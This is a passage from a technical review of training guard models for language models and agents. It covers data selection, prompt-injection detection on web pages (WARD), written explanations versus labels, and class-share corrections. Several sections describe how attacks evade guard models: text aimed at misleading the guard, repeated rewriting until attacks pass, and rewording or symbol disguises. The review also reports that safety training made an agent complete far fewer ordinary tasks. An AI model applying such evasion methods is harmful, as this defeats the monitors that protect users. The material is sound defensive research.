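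g = average over q of π_q · (gradient for the correct answer − gradient for the wrong answer)

score of an example = (gradient for the example) · g

A high score means that training on the example should make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The weight π_q is the model's existing preference for the correct answer, between 0 and 1. It keeps noisy or very difficult targets from dominating, but it also gives the risks the model handles worst the least influence on which examples are kept.

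The team trained Llama 3.1 on both datasets, which allows a rough comparison. It reached 78.2% on R-Judge with AgentDoG's tens of thousands of traces and 75.5% with the selected 1,000, so most of the benefit apparently doesn't require a huge dataset. The explanations may account for some of the second result, and the published results don't include a model trained on 1,000 random examples, so it's unknown how much the selection method contributed.

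More detailed labels also helped on ATBench. The team trained a variant of the four-billion-parameter model to give a verdict and to identify the source of the risk, the agent's failure and the resulting harm. Its accuracy on ATBench rose from 72.4% to 78.4%, and the implied false positive rate fell from 35% to 19%, but accuracy on R-Judge fell by about 2 points. The variant's diagnoses were right only 21% of the time on average, compared with 55% for a model trained specifically to make them. Training a model to diagnose the risk may therefore improve its verdicts even when most of its diagnoses are wrong.

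### Why AgentDoG misses attacks in single queries

The SingGuard Team tested both generations of AgentDoG on its cross-source test, a set of single queries made from public agent tests. AgentDoG had an F1 of 18%, and AgentDoG 1.5 had an F1 of 85%. The test has 2,315 attacks and 1,120 harmless queries, so an F1 of 18% means AgentDoG caught only about 10% to 15% of the attacks, whatever its precision.

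Unfamiliar risks are unlikely to be the main reason. Of the 562 original items behind the test, 158 come from ATBench. But *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that the team cut each item down. They kept only the injected text from attacks hidden in tool results, and only the user's message or the injected text from whole traces.

AgentDoG was trained to judge what an agent does, and these queries contain no agent. Under its labelling rule, a malicious request that nobody has acted on isn't an unsafe trace, so "safe" is arguably correct. With no tool list or steps, the queries also look unlike anything in its training data. Language may matter too, because at most 562 of the 3,435 queries are in English and the rest are translations.

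The mismatch can explain only part of the result, since AgentDoG 1.5 also learned from whole traces with the same rule. It has a newer base model, written explanations and far fewer training examples, and nobody has tested which of these explains its different result. Its 85% is also only four percentage points above the 81% that a program would score by flagging every query. A fairer test would put each query back into a short trace, once with an agent that complies and once with an agent that refuses, and check whether the verdict changes.

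Differences in format matter even between traces. Before testing AgentDoG 1.5 on traces from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and from OpenClaw, an agent that works across applications, its developers trained it further on each format. The four-billion-parameter model then reached 80% and 84% accuracy. They report no scores without the extra training.

### WARD: adding web data in stages

Cao and colleagues trained guard models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters and tested them after each addition of data. They started with pages from real websites and from the imitation platforms, separately and together. They then added 21,000 examples, half of them malicious pages that also contain text meant to mislead the guard model itself. In the last stage, a language model repeatedly rewrote attacks until some got past the guard model. A second check discarded invalid attacks, and the researchers trained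 the guard model on the rest.

The table shows the smaller model's recall as a percentage. The last column gives the share of test cases in which an attacker with ten attempts got past the guard model, so lower is better.

| Training data | WARD-Test | Popup | EIA | VPI | WASP | Text aimed at the guard | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation platforms | 95.3 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 99.4 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
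| Real websites | 86.4 | 100 | 100 | 76.5 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| Both | 98.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 98.7 | 100 | 62–89 | not tested |
| Plus text aimed at the guard | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 28.8 |
| Plus rewritten attacks | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.6 |

Each source helps most on tests that resemble it. The real websites carry attacks in pop-ups and banners. A model trained only on them caught every attack in Popup but missed almost a quarter in VPI, where many attacks appear in messages and emails. Training only on the imitation platforms reversed the pattern. The larger model showed the same differences. These results are clearer evidence than a comparison of finished guard models, although Cao and colleagues didn't keep the amount of data equal between rows.

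The later stages had little room to improve ordinary detection, and their benefit is almost entirely in the last two columns. The test for text aimed at the guard model used a form that wasn't in the training data, so the rise to 100% isn't just memorisation. But the malicious half of the added data contains such text and the harmless half doesn't, so the model may flag any page that contains it, including a harmless article about guard models. The ten-attempt test and the last training stage used the same language model as the attacker, so 5.6% is probably optimistic.

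The stage-by-stage results include only recall and attack success, so they don't show how each addition affected false alarms. Cao and colleagues did measure false alarms for the finished model, by running it alongside a web agent on 802 ordinary tasks. The smaller version wrongly flagged about 20 of 7,605 steps (0.26%), which caused the agent to fail three tasks. WebAgentGuard, an earlier guard model for web agents, flagged 13% of the steps.

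WARD also did well on plain text. On 1,700 questions, summaries and other tasks with injected instructions, attacks succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 46% to 92% for three other defences. The results don't include a false positive rate for these texts. Still, the contrast with AgentDoG's result on single queries supports the idea that the labelling rule matters as well as the format. WARD's rule is to flag instructions that conflict with the user's task, which applies to plain text as well as web pages.

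WARD judges one page at a time, so it can't recognise harm that is visible only across several steps. In one published failure, an inserted box offered made-up search results that matched the user's task, and the guard model let it through. Cao and colleagues note that a stricter model would catch more of these boxes but would also flag the helpful ones that real websites display.

### What safety traces do to an agent

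*AgentDoG 1.5* reports another ablation of trace data, this time on an agent rather than a guard model. The team trained one version of a four-billion-parameter Qwen agent on ordinary tool use alone and another on the same data plus safety traces, in which the agent refuses the harmful part of a task and tries to complete the rest. For a third version, the team used AgentDoG 1.5 to filter the safety traces, keeping 28,705 of 32,787. The table gives results in per cent.

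| Training data | Attacks that succeed (AgentSecurityBench) | Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDyn) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary tool use | 85.2 | 25.0 |
| Plus safety traces | 34.7 | 6.1 |
| Plus filtered safety traces | 23.8 | 6.1 |

Removing about an eighth of the safety traces lowered attack success by 11 points, so a guard model trained on traces can help clean other training data. But after safety training, with or without the filter, the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, even though the mixture had nearly two ordinary traces for every safety trace. On AgentDojo, another test of tool use, adding the filtered safety traces raised ordinary task completion from 36% to 43%, still far below the starting model's 77%.

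## Do written explanations improve the verdicts?

Some guard models write an explanation before giving a verdict. Suppose a user asks how to guess the new password an ex-partner has set on a photo account the two used to share. The policy and message are the same in both training formats, but the correct output differs:

| Format | Correct output in training |
|---|---|
| Label only | "harmful" |
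| Label with explanation | "The user wants to get into an account after someone else changed the password. The change suggests that the other person no longer allows access. Some of the photos may belong to the user, but guessing the password would still be unauthorised access. Verdict: harmful" |

If x is the message, r the explanation and y the verdict, the two losses are:

label-only loss = −log P(y | x)

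loss with explanation = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

The added term covers every token of the explanation, so the verdict is only a small part of what the model learns to predict. In *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the guard model trained with explanations writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for a label-only version. To keep the verdict from counting too little, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) averages the loss over the label separately from the loss over the rest of the final output, then combines the averages.

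### How developers produce the explanations

Most safety datasets have labels but no explanations, so developers usually give a larger language model the message, the answer and the dataset's label, and ask it to explain the label. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for about 127,500 examples from the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. If a label is wrong, this method produces an argument for the wrong verdict.

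In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) used the same method with DeepSeek-R1, then read 100 of the explanations. Many were repetitive or far too long, and some mentioned the correct label that DeepSeek-R1 had been given, which a guard model doesn't have in use. They filtered out such explanations with text-matching rules and a language model judge, and generated replacements. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three rounds of automated checking and revision for a guard model that also handles images, video and audio.

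If the explaining model has to produce its own verdict, developers can compare it with the known label and discard explanations whose verdict doesn't match. Islam and colleagues discard only part of the explanation. Their explaining model writes an argument that a prompt is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. When its verdict is wrong, they drop the verdict and the comparison but keep both arguments at a quarter of the usual weight.

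### GuardReasoner: a large gain over labels alone

Liu and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes and tested them on 13 public benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, labels only | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Four datasets, labels only | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
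| Four datasets with explanations | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Plus training on difficult examples | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

On average, mixing four datasets did about as well as using WildGuard's data alone for the two smaller models, and much worse for the largest. These averages combine large gains and large losses. In the one-billion-parameter model, the mixture raised F1 by about 8 points on prompts and 6 on responses, but lowered it from 88% to 68% on refusals. WildGuard's data has refusal labels, whereas the other datasets were built mainly to label harm, which may explain the drop.

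Training with explanations raised the smallest model's published average by 6.30 points. The true gain may be larger, because the published average for the label-only mixture (74.71%) is higher than the mean of its three task scores (72.28%).

The last row adds training on examples near the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues sampled several outputs for each training example and kept the examples that had both right and wrong verdicts. They also trained three more models on different parts of the data to find further examples of this kind. They then paired a correct output with an incorrect one and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one output over another:

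loss = −α · log σ(β · [log(P(correct) / P₀(correct)) − log(P(wrong) / P₀(wrong))])

P is the probability under the model being trained, P₀ is the probability before this stage, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the earlier model. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples with more wrong outputs. This stage added 0.7 to 1 point, far less than the explanations appeared to add.

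### LeanGuard: the same data without explanations

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested the explanations directly by training pairs of models on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training data included the explanations. The table gives average F1 over the same three tasks and 13 benchmarks, from three training runs per setting.

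| Base model | Parameters | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and classifies it but doesn't write text. The trained version, which Na named LeanGuard, scored slightly higher than the released GuardReasoner models with one billion (82.05%) and three billion parameters (82.50%).

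Na concludes that explanations don't improve accuracy on current benchmarks. Either the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help, or guard models don't need it. The evidence is strongest for the one-billion-parameter Llama. Na extends the conclusion to three-billion-parameter models without training a label-only model of that size, and leaves out the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which scored 84%. LeanGuard lost only about 2.5 points when 30% of its training labels were wrong, but Na didn't repeat that test on a model trained with explanations.

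### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used the same benchmarks and the same one-billion-parameter base model, and their scores with explanations are nearly equal (81.0% and 81.4%). With labels alone, however, Liu and colleagues report 74.7% and Na reports 81.4%.

The lower figure probably underestimates label-only training. Much of the gap comes from refusals. If the label-only mixture had kept the refusal score from WildGuard's data, its average would have been about 79%, only 2 points below the version with explanations. Oddly, the eight-billion-parameter label-only model also scored 7 points lower than the one-billion-parameter one. WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on labels alone, averaged 82% in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

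Liu and colleagues also trained their models more, updating all the weights over three passes through the data, whereas Na made one pass and used LoRA for the larger models. Learning to write explanations may take more training than learning to give labels, so Na's setup could have put explanations at a disadvantage. But even with more training, the GuardReasoner of that size scored only 0.6 points higher than Na's label-only Llama.

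Sreedhar and colleagues made a third comparison with WildGuard's data and larger base models. On public safety tests, explanations raised F1 from 83.2% to 84.1% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama and from 80.7% to 83.0% for a four-billion-parameter Gemma. The controlled comparisons suggest a gain of zero to about 2 points for Llama and Gemma models, well below 6.

The gain also depends on the test. On OpenAI's moderation set, explanations raised Llama's score by 7 points and Gemma's by 10, but on WildGuard's own prompts both models did slightly worse with them. Explanations may therefore help most when a test's definition of harm differs from the one in the training data. This can't explain every result, since Roblox Guard 1.0 did better on its own test without explanations, and AprielGuard scored lower on agent workflows when it wrote explanations.

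### Does the explanation change the verdict?

A guard model writes its explanation from the message alone, so the explanation can't add new information and can help only by breaking a difficult judgement into easier steps. Na argues that it doesn't do this, because the model reaches its verdict before it writes the explanation. When Na had the model write new explanations for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only 5% of the inputs. Na also applied a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal state just before the verdict, to the state early in the explanation. Its average confidence was nearly the same at both points.

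The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because every new explanation could be correcting the same initial mistake. The verdict would then stay the same across explanations, even though each explanation had changed the model's initial answer. Measuring the effect of explanations requires comparing these verdicts with the one the model gives without an explanation.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared verdicts with and without written explanations. A general eight-billion-parameter Llama with no guard training wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. With explanations, it correctly judged 705 of those texts safe but wrongly flagged 63 others that it had judged safe before. Explanations can therefore change verdicts, at least in a model that hasn't already learned the task from labelled examples.

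Explanations can also make a model more confident in a wrong verdict. In one case, the model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of the explanation and 99% by the end. Chegini and colleagues found that this probability also rose on average across false alarms, including in a model fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. Some increase is inevitable because they selected cases that ended with the verdict "unsafe".

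### Why explanations can lower recall

Extreme confidence is a problem for operators who need few false alarms. If the model writes a persuasive but mistaken argument that a harmless message is harmful, that message can score as high as a real attack, and no threshold will separate the two.

Chegini and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model with and without written explanations. At the usual threshold, explanations raised accuracy from about 77% to 81%. But when they limited the false positive rate to 1%, recall was 13.8% with explanations and 40.0% without. In 100,000 messages of which 1% are harmful, the model would raise about 990 false alarms either way, but it would catch 138 harmful messages with explanations and 400 without. Na found a similar gap at the same limit, with recall of 10.1% for a guard model that writes explanations and 44.8% for LeanGuard, which doesn't, though the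 two models also differ in design.

One remedy is to run the model both with and without explanations and average the scores. For a general 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave 82.2% accuracy and 33.0% recall at the 1% limit. The figures were 81.8% and 24.1% with explanations, and 80.5% and 36.1% without them. Averaging gets most of both benefits but takes more compute than either method alone.

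### Short explanations and difficult examples

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested how long the explanations need to be and how many a guard model needs. The table shows F1 in per cent for the eight-billion-parameter Llama. The custom-policy tests supply rules that weren't in the training data.

| Training on WildGuard's data | Public safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
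| Full explanations | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Full explanations, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| One-sentence explanations | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Both formats, tested without explanations | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Both formats, tested with explanations | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Full explanations, difficult examples repeated | 84.8 | 87.5 |

On the public tests, explanations averaging 15 tokens worked as well as ones averaging 300. A model trained with explanations on half of its examples did slightly better than the label-only model, even when it gave its verdict without writing an explanation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on explanations, and the model wouldn't need to write them after training to get that part.

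Training on 5,000 examples with explanations matched training on the full dataset. With only 500 examples, F1 fell to about 75%, below the untrained model's 77%, but making 50 passes through them raised it to 83%. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce the amount of data needed. But they didn't train a label-only model on 5,000 examples for comparison, and Na's label-only encoder, when trained on a quarter of its data, came within 1.5 points of its score with all of it.

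Sreedhar and colleagues looked for examples near the decision boundary by having the trained model judge each training example four times. It was right all four times on 85% of them. They treated examples with two or three correct verdicts as difficult, added them to the training set again and ran a second round of fine-tuning. Examples the model nearly always gets wrong are more likely to be mislabelled, so repeating those could do harm. The extra round added about half a point, which is about as much as scores varied between models trained on different random samples of 5,000. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the overall score by 1.1 points.

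### Following custom policies

Explanations helped more with custom policies, raising F1 by 3.3 points. Nearly all of that came from CoSA, a test whose rules suit a particular setting and can contradict the usual ones. For example, a game studio may allow insults that a general chatbot wouldn't. The CoSA score rose from 81.8% to 88.2%, while the other test, which covers subjects such as financial and tax advice, barely changed. One-sentence explanations kept less than a third of the overall gain, so longer explanations seem useful when the model applies an unfamiliar rule. The Gemma model gained only 0.3 points on custom policies, so the benefit may depend on the base model.

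Sreedhar and colleagues then added dialogue moderation data, which teaches a model to judge whether a user has strayed from the topics a chatbot is allowed to discuss. The dataset has 1,080 conversations across nine subject areas, each with its own instructions. For example, a banking assistant's instructions might allow questions about accounts but not about investments. The model has to read the instructions to answer correctly, much as it does with DynaGuard's business rules, even though none of this data concerns harm.

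Adding the dialogue data to full explanations raised the custom-policy average from 87.1% to 89.3% and the CoSA score from 86.2% to 90.9%. Adding it to one-sentence explanations raised the average from 85.4% to 87.6%, about the same as with full explanations alone. The team didn't add the dialogue data to a label-only model, so the gain may come from the varied instructions and not depend on explanations.

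### How much slower are explanations?

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than a guard model that writes explanations. This assumes that the model reprocesses the whole message for every token it writes, but language models normally store and reuse those calculations. Measured delays are much smaller on servers that process many requests together. Liu and colleagues report an increase from 14 to 36 milliseconds per query for their largest model. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, full explanations increased the time by 171% and one-sentence explanations by 35%. The difference can be far larger when a device handles one request at a time, because the model has to write tokens one after another.

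Zhu and colleagues penalised explanation length during reinforcement learning, but only when both of the model's verdicts were correct. Explanations could therefore still be longer on examples that were difficult for the model. Average output fell from about 280 tokens to 177 with little change in F1.

A model can also be trained to reason internally, without writing an explanation. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, first trained a model on GuardReasoner's explanations, then replaced them one step at a time with internal calculations. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 84.2% on harmful prompts, compared with 84.4% for GuardReasoner, and ran 12.9 times faster. Given Na's results, a model trained only on the labels in the same data might have done as well.

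### Are the explanations useful for audits?

An operator may want explanations even if they don't improve accuracy, for example to handle appeals or find mistakes in a policy. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing three people examples on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark's label, along with the model's verdict and explanation. The reviewers corrected many labels, and the largest model's average F1 rose from 84% to 91%. But they reviewed only apparent errors, so the corrections could only raise GuardReasoner's score. The study also didn't compare reviews with and without explanations, so some reviewers may simply have found the explanations persuasive.

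A convincing explanation may also not reflect how the model reached its verdict. The guard model built by Islam and colleagues gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning and reconstructs an explanation only on request. Swapping in internal states from a prompt with the opposite label made the model less confident in the correct verdict, so those states influence its decisions. But the reconstruction is trained to match another model's explanation, and when one annotator checked 100 examples, the check mainly measured how closely the two matched.

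Writing explanations only on request takes much less compute, as Na points out. If an operator requested them only for flagged messages, and the guard model flagged 3% of traffic, the model would write 97% fewer explanations. Messages that it wrongly let through would have no explanation to review.

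## How do the proportions of the mixture change the verdicts?

A guard model's verdicts depend on the share of harmful examples in its training data, the share of each component within a class (such as how many of the harmless examples are hard negatives), and the decision threshold. Changing the share of harmful examples affects verdicts even if no new text is added. In ablations, most developers remove a component without replacing it, which also changes that share.

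| What changes | Example | Retraining needed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class share | two harmless examples for each harmful one, instead of one | yes | most scores move in the same direction |
| Component share | hard negatives replace half of the exam questions | yes | some scores rise and others fall |
| Threshold | 0.9 instead of 0.5 | no | fewer flags, same scores |

Developers often change two of these at once. *ReasoningShield* (2025), which describes a guard model for the written reasoning of language models, added about 1,060 harmless Alpaca examples to prevent false alarms. This also raised the share of safe examples from 35% to 45%, so any drop in false alarms could come from the new text or from the higher share of safe examples.

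### Why a balanced mixture overstates risk

Many developers train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *PromptShield* (2025), for instance, uses about 10,000 of each to detect prompt injections. A model trained this way starts from even odds that a message is harmful, before it processes the text. If 1% of real messages are harmful, the model should start from odds of 1 to 99.

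Odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. With t for the share of harmful examples in training, Bayes' rule gives

training odds = t / (1 − t) × P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)

Only the first factor depends on the class share. Replacing it with the same factor for deployment, where the harmful share is d, gives the correction:

deployment odds = training odds × [d(1 − t)] / [t(1 − d)]

Suppose harmful messages make up 50% of the training data (t) and 1% of deployment traffic (d), and the guard model gives a message a score of 0.90. The training odds are 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The correction factor is (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.99), or about 0.0101, so the deployment odds are about 0.091. This means about one in 12 messages with this score is harmful, not the nine in ten that the score suggests. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), a study of decision trees, describes a correction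 of this kind and reports that leaving it out almost always lowers overall accuracy.

The correction doesn't change the ranking of messages by score, so an operator can apply it by moving the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.99 flags only messages that are more likely harmful than not. The usual threshold of 0.5 flags every message with at least a 1% chance of harm, which makes sense only if missing a harmful message is as bad as 99 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the right threshold is about 0.83.

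The operator also needs to know d. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) estimates it from the classifier's own decisions and its known error rates. For a guard model with recall r and false positive rate f that flags a share q of its traffic, the estimate is

d = (q − f) / (r − f)

If a classifier has the 90% recall and 2% false positive rate from the 100,000-message example and flags 2.88% of traffic, the estimated harmful share is 1%. If its false positive rate is really 2.5%, the same flags imply a harmful share of only 0.43%. The estimate is therefore least reliable when harm is rare, which is also when the correction matters most.

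### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages in deployment each look like the training examples of the same class. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls this prior shift, because only the class shares change. *Shift Happens* (2021) contrasts it with concept shift, in which the relationship between a text and its label changes. Concept shift would happen if an operator adopted a different policy, and no formula based on class shares can correct for it.

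Attackers deliberately break the assumption by rewording their requests until the requests no longer resemble known attacks. A real attack may then score only 0.50, which the correction lowers to 0.01. Synthetic data also breaks the assumption, because real users don't write like the generator.

The simple correction also fails when hard negatives are overrepresented in training. Suppose they make up half of the harmless training examples but only 5% of harmless traffic. Because training overrepresents them tenfold, the deployment odds of harm for a message that resembles one must be multiplied by another 10. A score of 0.90 then becomes about 0.48 instead of 0.08. An operator who applies the simple correction to every message would therefore underestimate the risk in the topics that the hard negatives cover.

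The formula also assumes that the score is well calibrated, meaning that a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found that the models tend to be overconfident. WildGuard had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy on prompts, at 14.4 points, but the gap grew to 34.9 points on jailbreak prompts, even though its F1 there was 92.8%. If an overconfident model scores a message 0.999 when it should score 0.90, the corrected probability is 0.91 instead of 0.08.

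Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled data, can reduce overconfidence. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), it cut the average gap from 4.3 to 1.5 points for a guard model trained on labels alone. The paper also reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that writes explanations were practically zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust the threshold.

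### Which errors can a threshold repair?

Raising the threshold removes only the false alarms that score below the harmful messages an operator wants to catch. Removing the rest without missing those messages requires different training data.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) kept the class share at 50% and varied the source of the harmless examples. One guard model's harmless examples were 450 ordinary WildChat prompts, and another's were 450 harmless requests that contain a harm word. Without ordinary prompts in training, the second model gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score near 1. Its threshold had to rise to 0.9995, which reduced recall to 40%, and to 18% on outside data. Training on both kinds of harmless text restored the first model's results. Using 1,500 requests with harm words instead of 450 brought no further benefit.

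Retraining can also reduce false alarms by lowering all the scores, so developers should check whether changing the threshold would have done the same. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports such a check for two prompt-injection detectors retrained after adding 419 hard negatives to their data. When the original detectors used the retrained detectors' thresholds, their false alarms on hard negatives barely changed, so the improvement came from the data. But the improvement was mostly limited to curated, template-like sentences, and the retrained detectors still raised false alarms on a set of 872 harmless texts from outside sources.

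Reducing missed harms can also require new data. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter guard model that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The model did relatively badly on openly harmful requests, so the team added 1,000 examples of harmful intent to its training data. F1 rose by 7.8 points on a test of such requests and fell by 0.2 points on a test of prompt injection. If the model had become more likely to flag everything, its prompt injection score would probably have fallen further.

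### Qwen3Guard: using class shares to find borderline examples

Qwen3Guard's developers used the effect of class shares to label their data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a preliminary experiment in which doubling the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, compared with a balanced mixture, made the model more permissive and changed some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe". The correction formula predicts this. With two safe examples for every unsafe one, the odds of harm are half as large, so a text that would score between 0.50 and 0.67 after balanced training falls below 0.5.

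Few of the team's examples had the third label, "controversial", which is for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. They used this procedure to find more:

1. They split the training data into two equal halves, A and B.
2. On half A, they trained two models with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, and used a validation set to choose ratios that made one model strict and the other loose.
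3. Both models labelled half B. If they disagreed about a text, the team labelled it "controversial".
4. The team trained two more models on half B and used them to label half A in the same way.
5. They split the data again and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a teacher to correct labelling errors, again training on one half to relabel the other.

The report describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples, which contradicts the preliminary experiment. The two descriptions are probably swapped. This doesn't affect the method, which uses only the disagreements between the two models.

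The table compares four-billion-parameter models trained with and without the third label, before the teacher's corrections. It gives F1 in per cent, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Two labels | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
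| WildGuard, prompts | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average of seven prompt tests | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Average of seven response tests | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

The third label helps most on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, which label harm more permissively than the other tests. On prompts, neither setting beats the two-label model on average. Choosing the better setting for each test raises the average to 89.4%, so the gain depends on an operator knowing which setting suits the policy. The comparison doesn't include a two-label model with a different threshold for each test, which might have achieved part of the gain.

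Disagreement between the two models also doesn't prove that people would disagree, because some of the texts may just be difficult or mislabelled. But the large, opposite effects on Aegis and ToxicChat suggest that real policies differ on many of them. The teacher's corrections added another 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

### How to help a rare category

Class shares matter within the harmful examples too. The original Llama Guard data had 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on suicide and self-harm. With an ordinary loss, each prompt counts equally, so mistakes on self-harm barely affect training. Developers can change the balance in several ways:

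| Method | Criminal planning | Suicide and self-harm | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 500 per category | 500 prompts | 89 prompts | discards 3,415 prompts |
| Oversampling | 3,915 prompts | each prompt appears about 44 times | the model may memorise the wording |
| Inverse-frequency weights | weight 1 | weight 44 | one wrong label counts 44 times |
| Inverse-square-root weights | weight 1 | weight 6.6 | self-harm still counts for less overall |

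*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) defines the two kinds of weights as 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in a category. The table scales them so that the larger category has a weight of 1. Another option, focal loss, gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently, whatever their category.

A cap suits a developer who has far more data than needed. *DT-Guard* (2026) capped its large risk categories and kept its rare ones when it reduced 1.12 million examples to 811,897. Of the remaining examples, 55% are safe, 39% are unsafe and 5.5% are borderline. SingGuard-NSFA also uses a cap, but applies it to the whole negative class, with a limit of three negatives per positive.

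None of these methods adds new self-harm prompts. As *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) points out, resampling and weighting can only use the rare examples a developer already has. If none of the 89 prompts contains a certain slang term, copying them 44 times won't teach the classifier that term.

Reweighting can still make better use of a small category. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a biology study, found that the rare cell types with the fewest training examples gained most from alternatives to the ordinary loss (a correlation of −0.77 over 19 types). The gains are probably overstated, because the study picked the best of six losses separately for each cell type. It also left out four types that the model didn't recognise well with any loss.

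Class weights also change the correction to the scores. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), a classifier trained with class weights produces scores that reflect those weights instead of the class shares in the data. If 3.7% of the examples are harmful and each counts 26 times as much as a harmless one, t in the correction is 50%, not 3.7%.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on a set of answers from seven chatbots with that harmful share. Its oversampling and undersampling both raised the share to 20%. With roughly 1,100 harmful and 28,600 harmless training examples, oversampling repeats each harmful example six or seven times, while undersampling discards about 85% of the harmless ones.

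The best method depended on the model. Weighted loss worked best for Llama Guard 3, oversampling for WildGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, focal loss for a classifier called LAYA, and the ordinary loss for ProtectAI's detector. Undersampling was not the best method for any of them. Mishra and colleagues chose the best method mainly by recall, which favours methods that flag more. Their main results give scores only for the method chosen for each model, so it is unclear how much the choice matters.

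Undersampling harmless prompts seems to have increased false alarms in another study. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts, once with the natural harmful share of 7.2% and once with a balanced set. Both sets had 1,168 harmful prompts, but the balanced one had only 1,168 harmless prompts instead of 15,099. On a test with 532 harmless and 133 harmful prompts, the published rates work out to one false alarm and eight misses for the natural mixture, and five of each for the balanced one. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the natural class share, but chance or the loss of 92% of the harmless prompts could also explain it.

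### Training in stages

Giving examples from rare categories heavy weights or copying them many times from the start can distort what a model learns about language in general. Staged training avoids this by first training on the data as it is and correcting the balance later. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes deferred reweighting, which uses the ordinary loss for the first part of training and then adds inverse-frequency weights. Another version freezes the model's internal representation after the first stage and retrains only the final classifier on balanced data, so a rare category can affect the decision boundary without changing how the model represents everything else.

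A corrective second stage can also target a guard model's current errors. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor repeatedly updates against new threats. Each time, the team retrain it from the base model on all the data they have kept. If the result falls short, they add a reinforcement learning stage that penalises missed harm more than false alarms and gives more weight to examples the model still gets wrong.

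In one update, this stage raised F1 on role-play attacks from 93.5% to 98.4% and improved the scores on all four threats from earlier updates. However, F1 fell from 73.2% to 68.7% on attacks disguised in mathematical symbols, which weren't in the training data yet. Correcting a guard model's known errors can evidently make it worse at detecting attacks that the correction didn't cover.

### What happens when only the proportions change?

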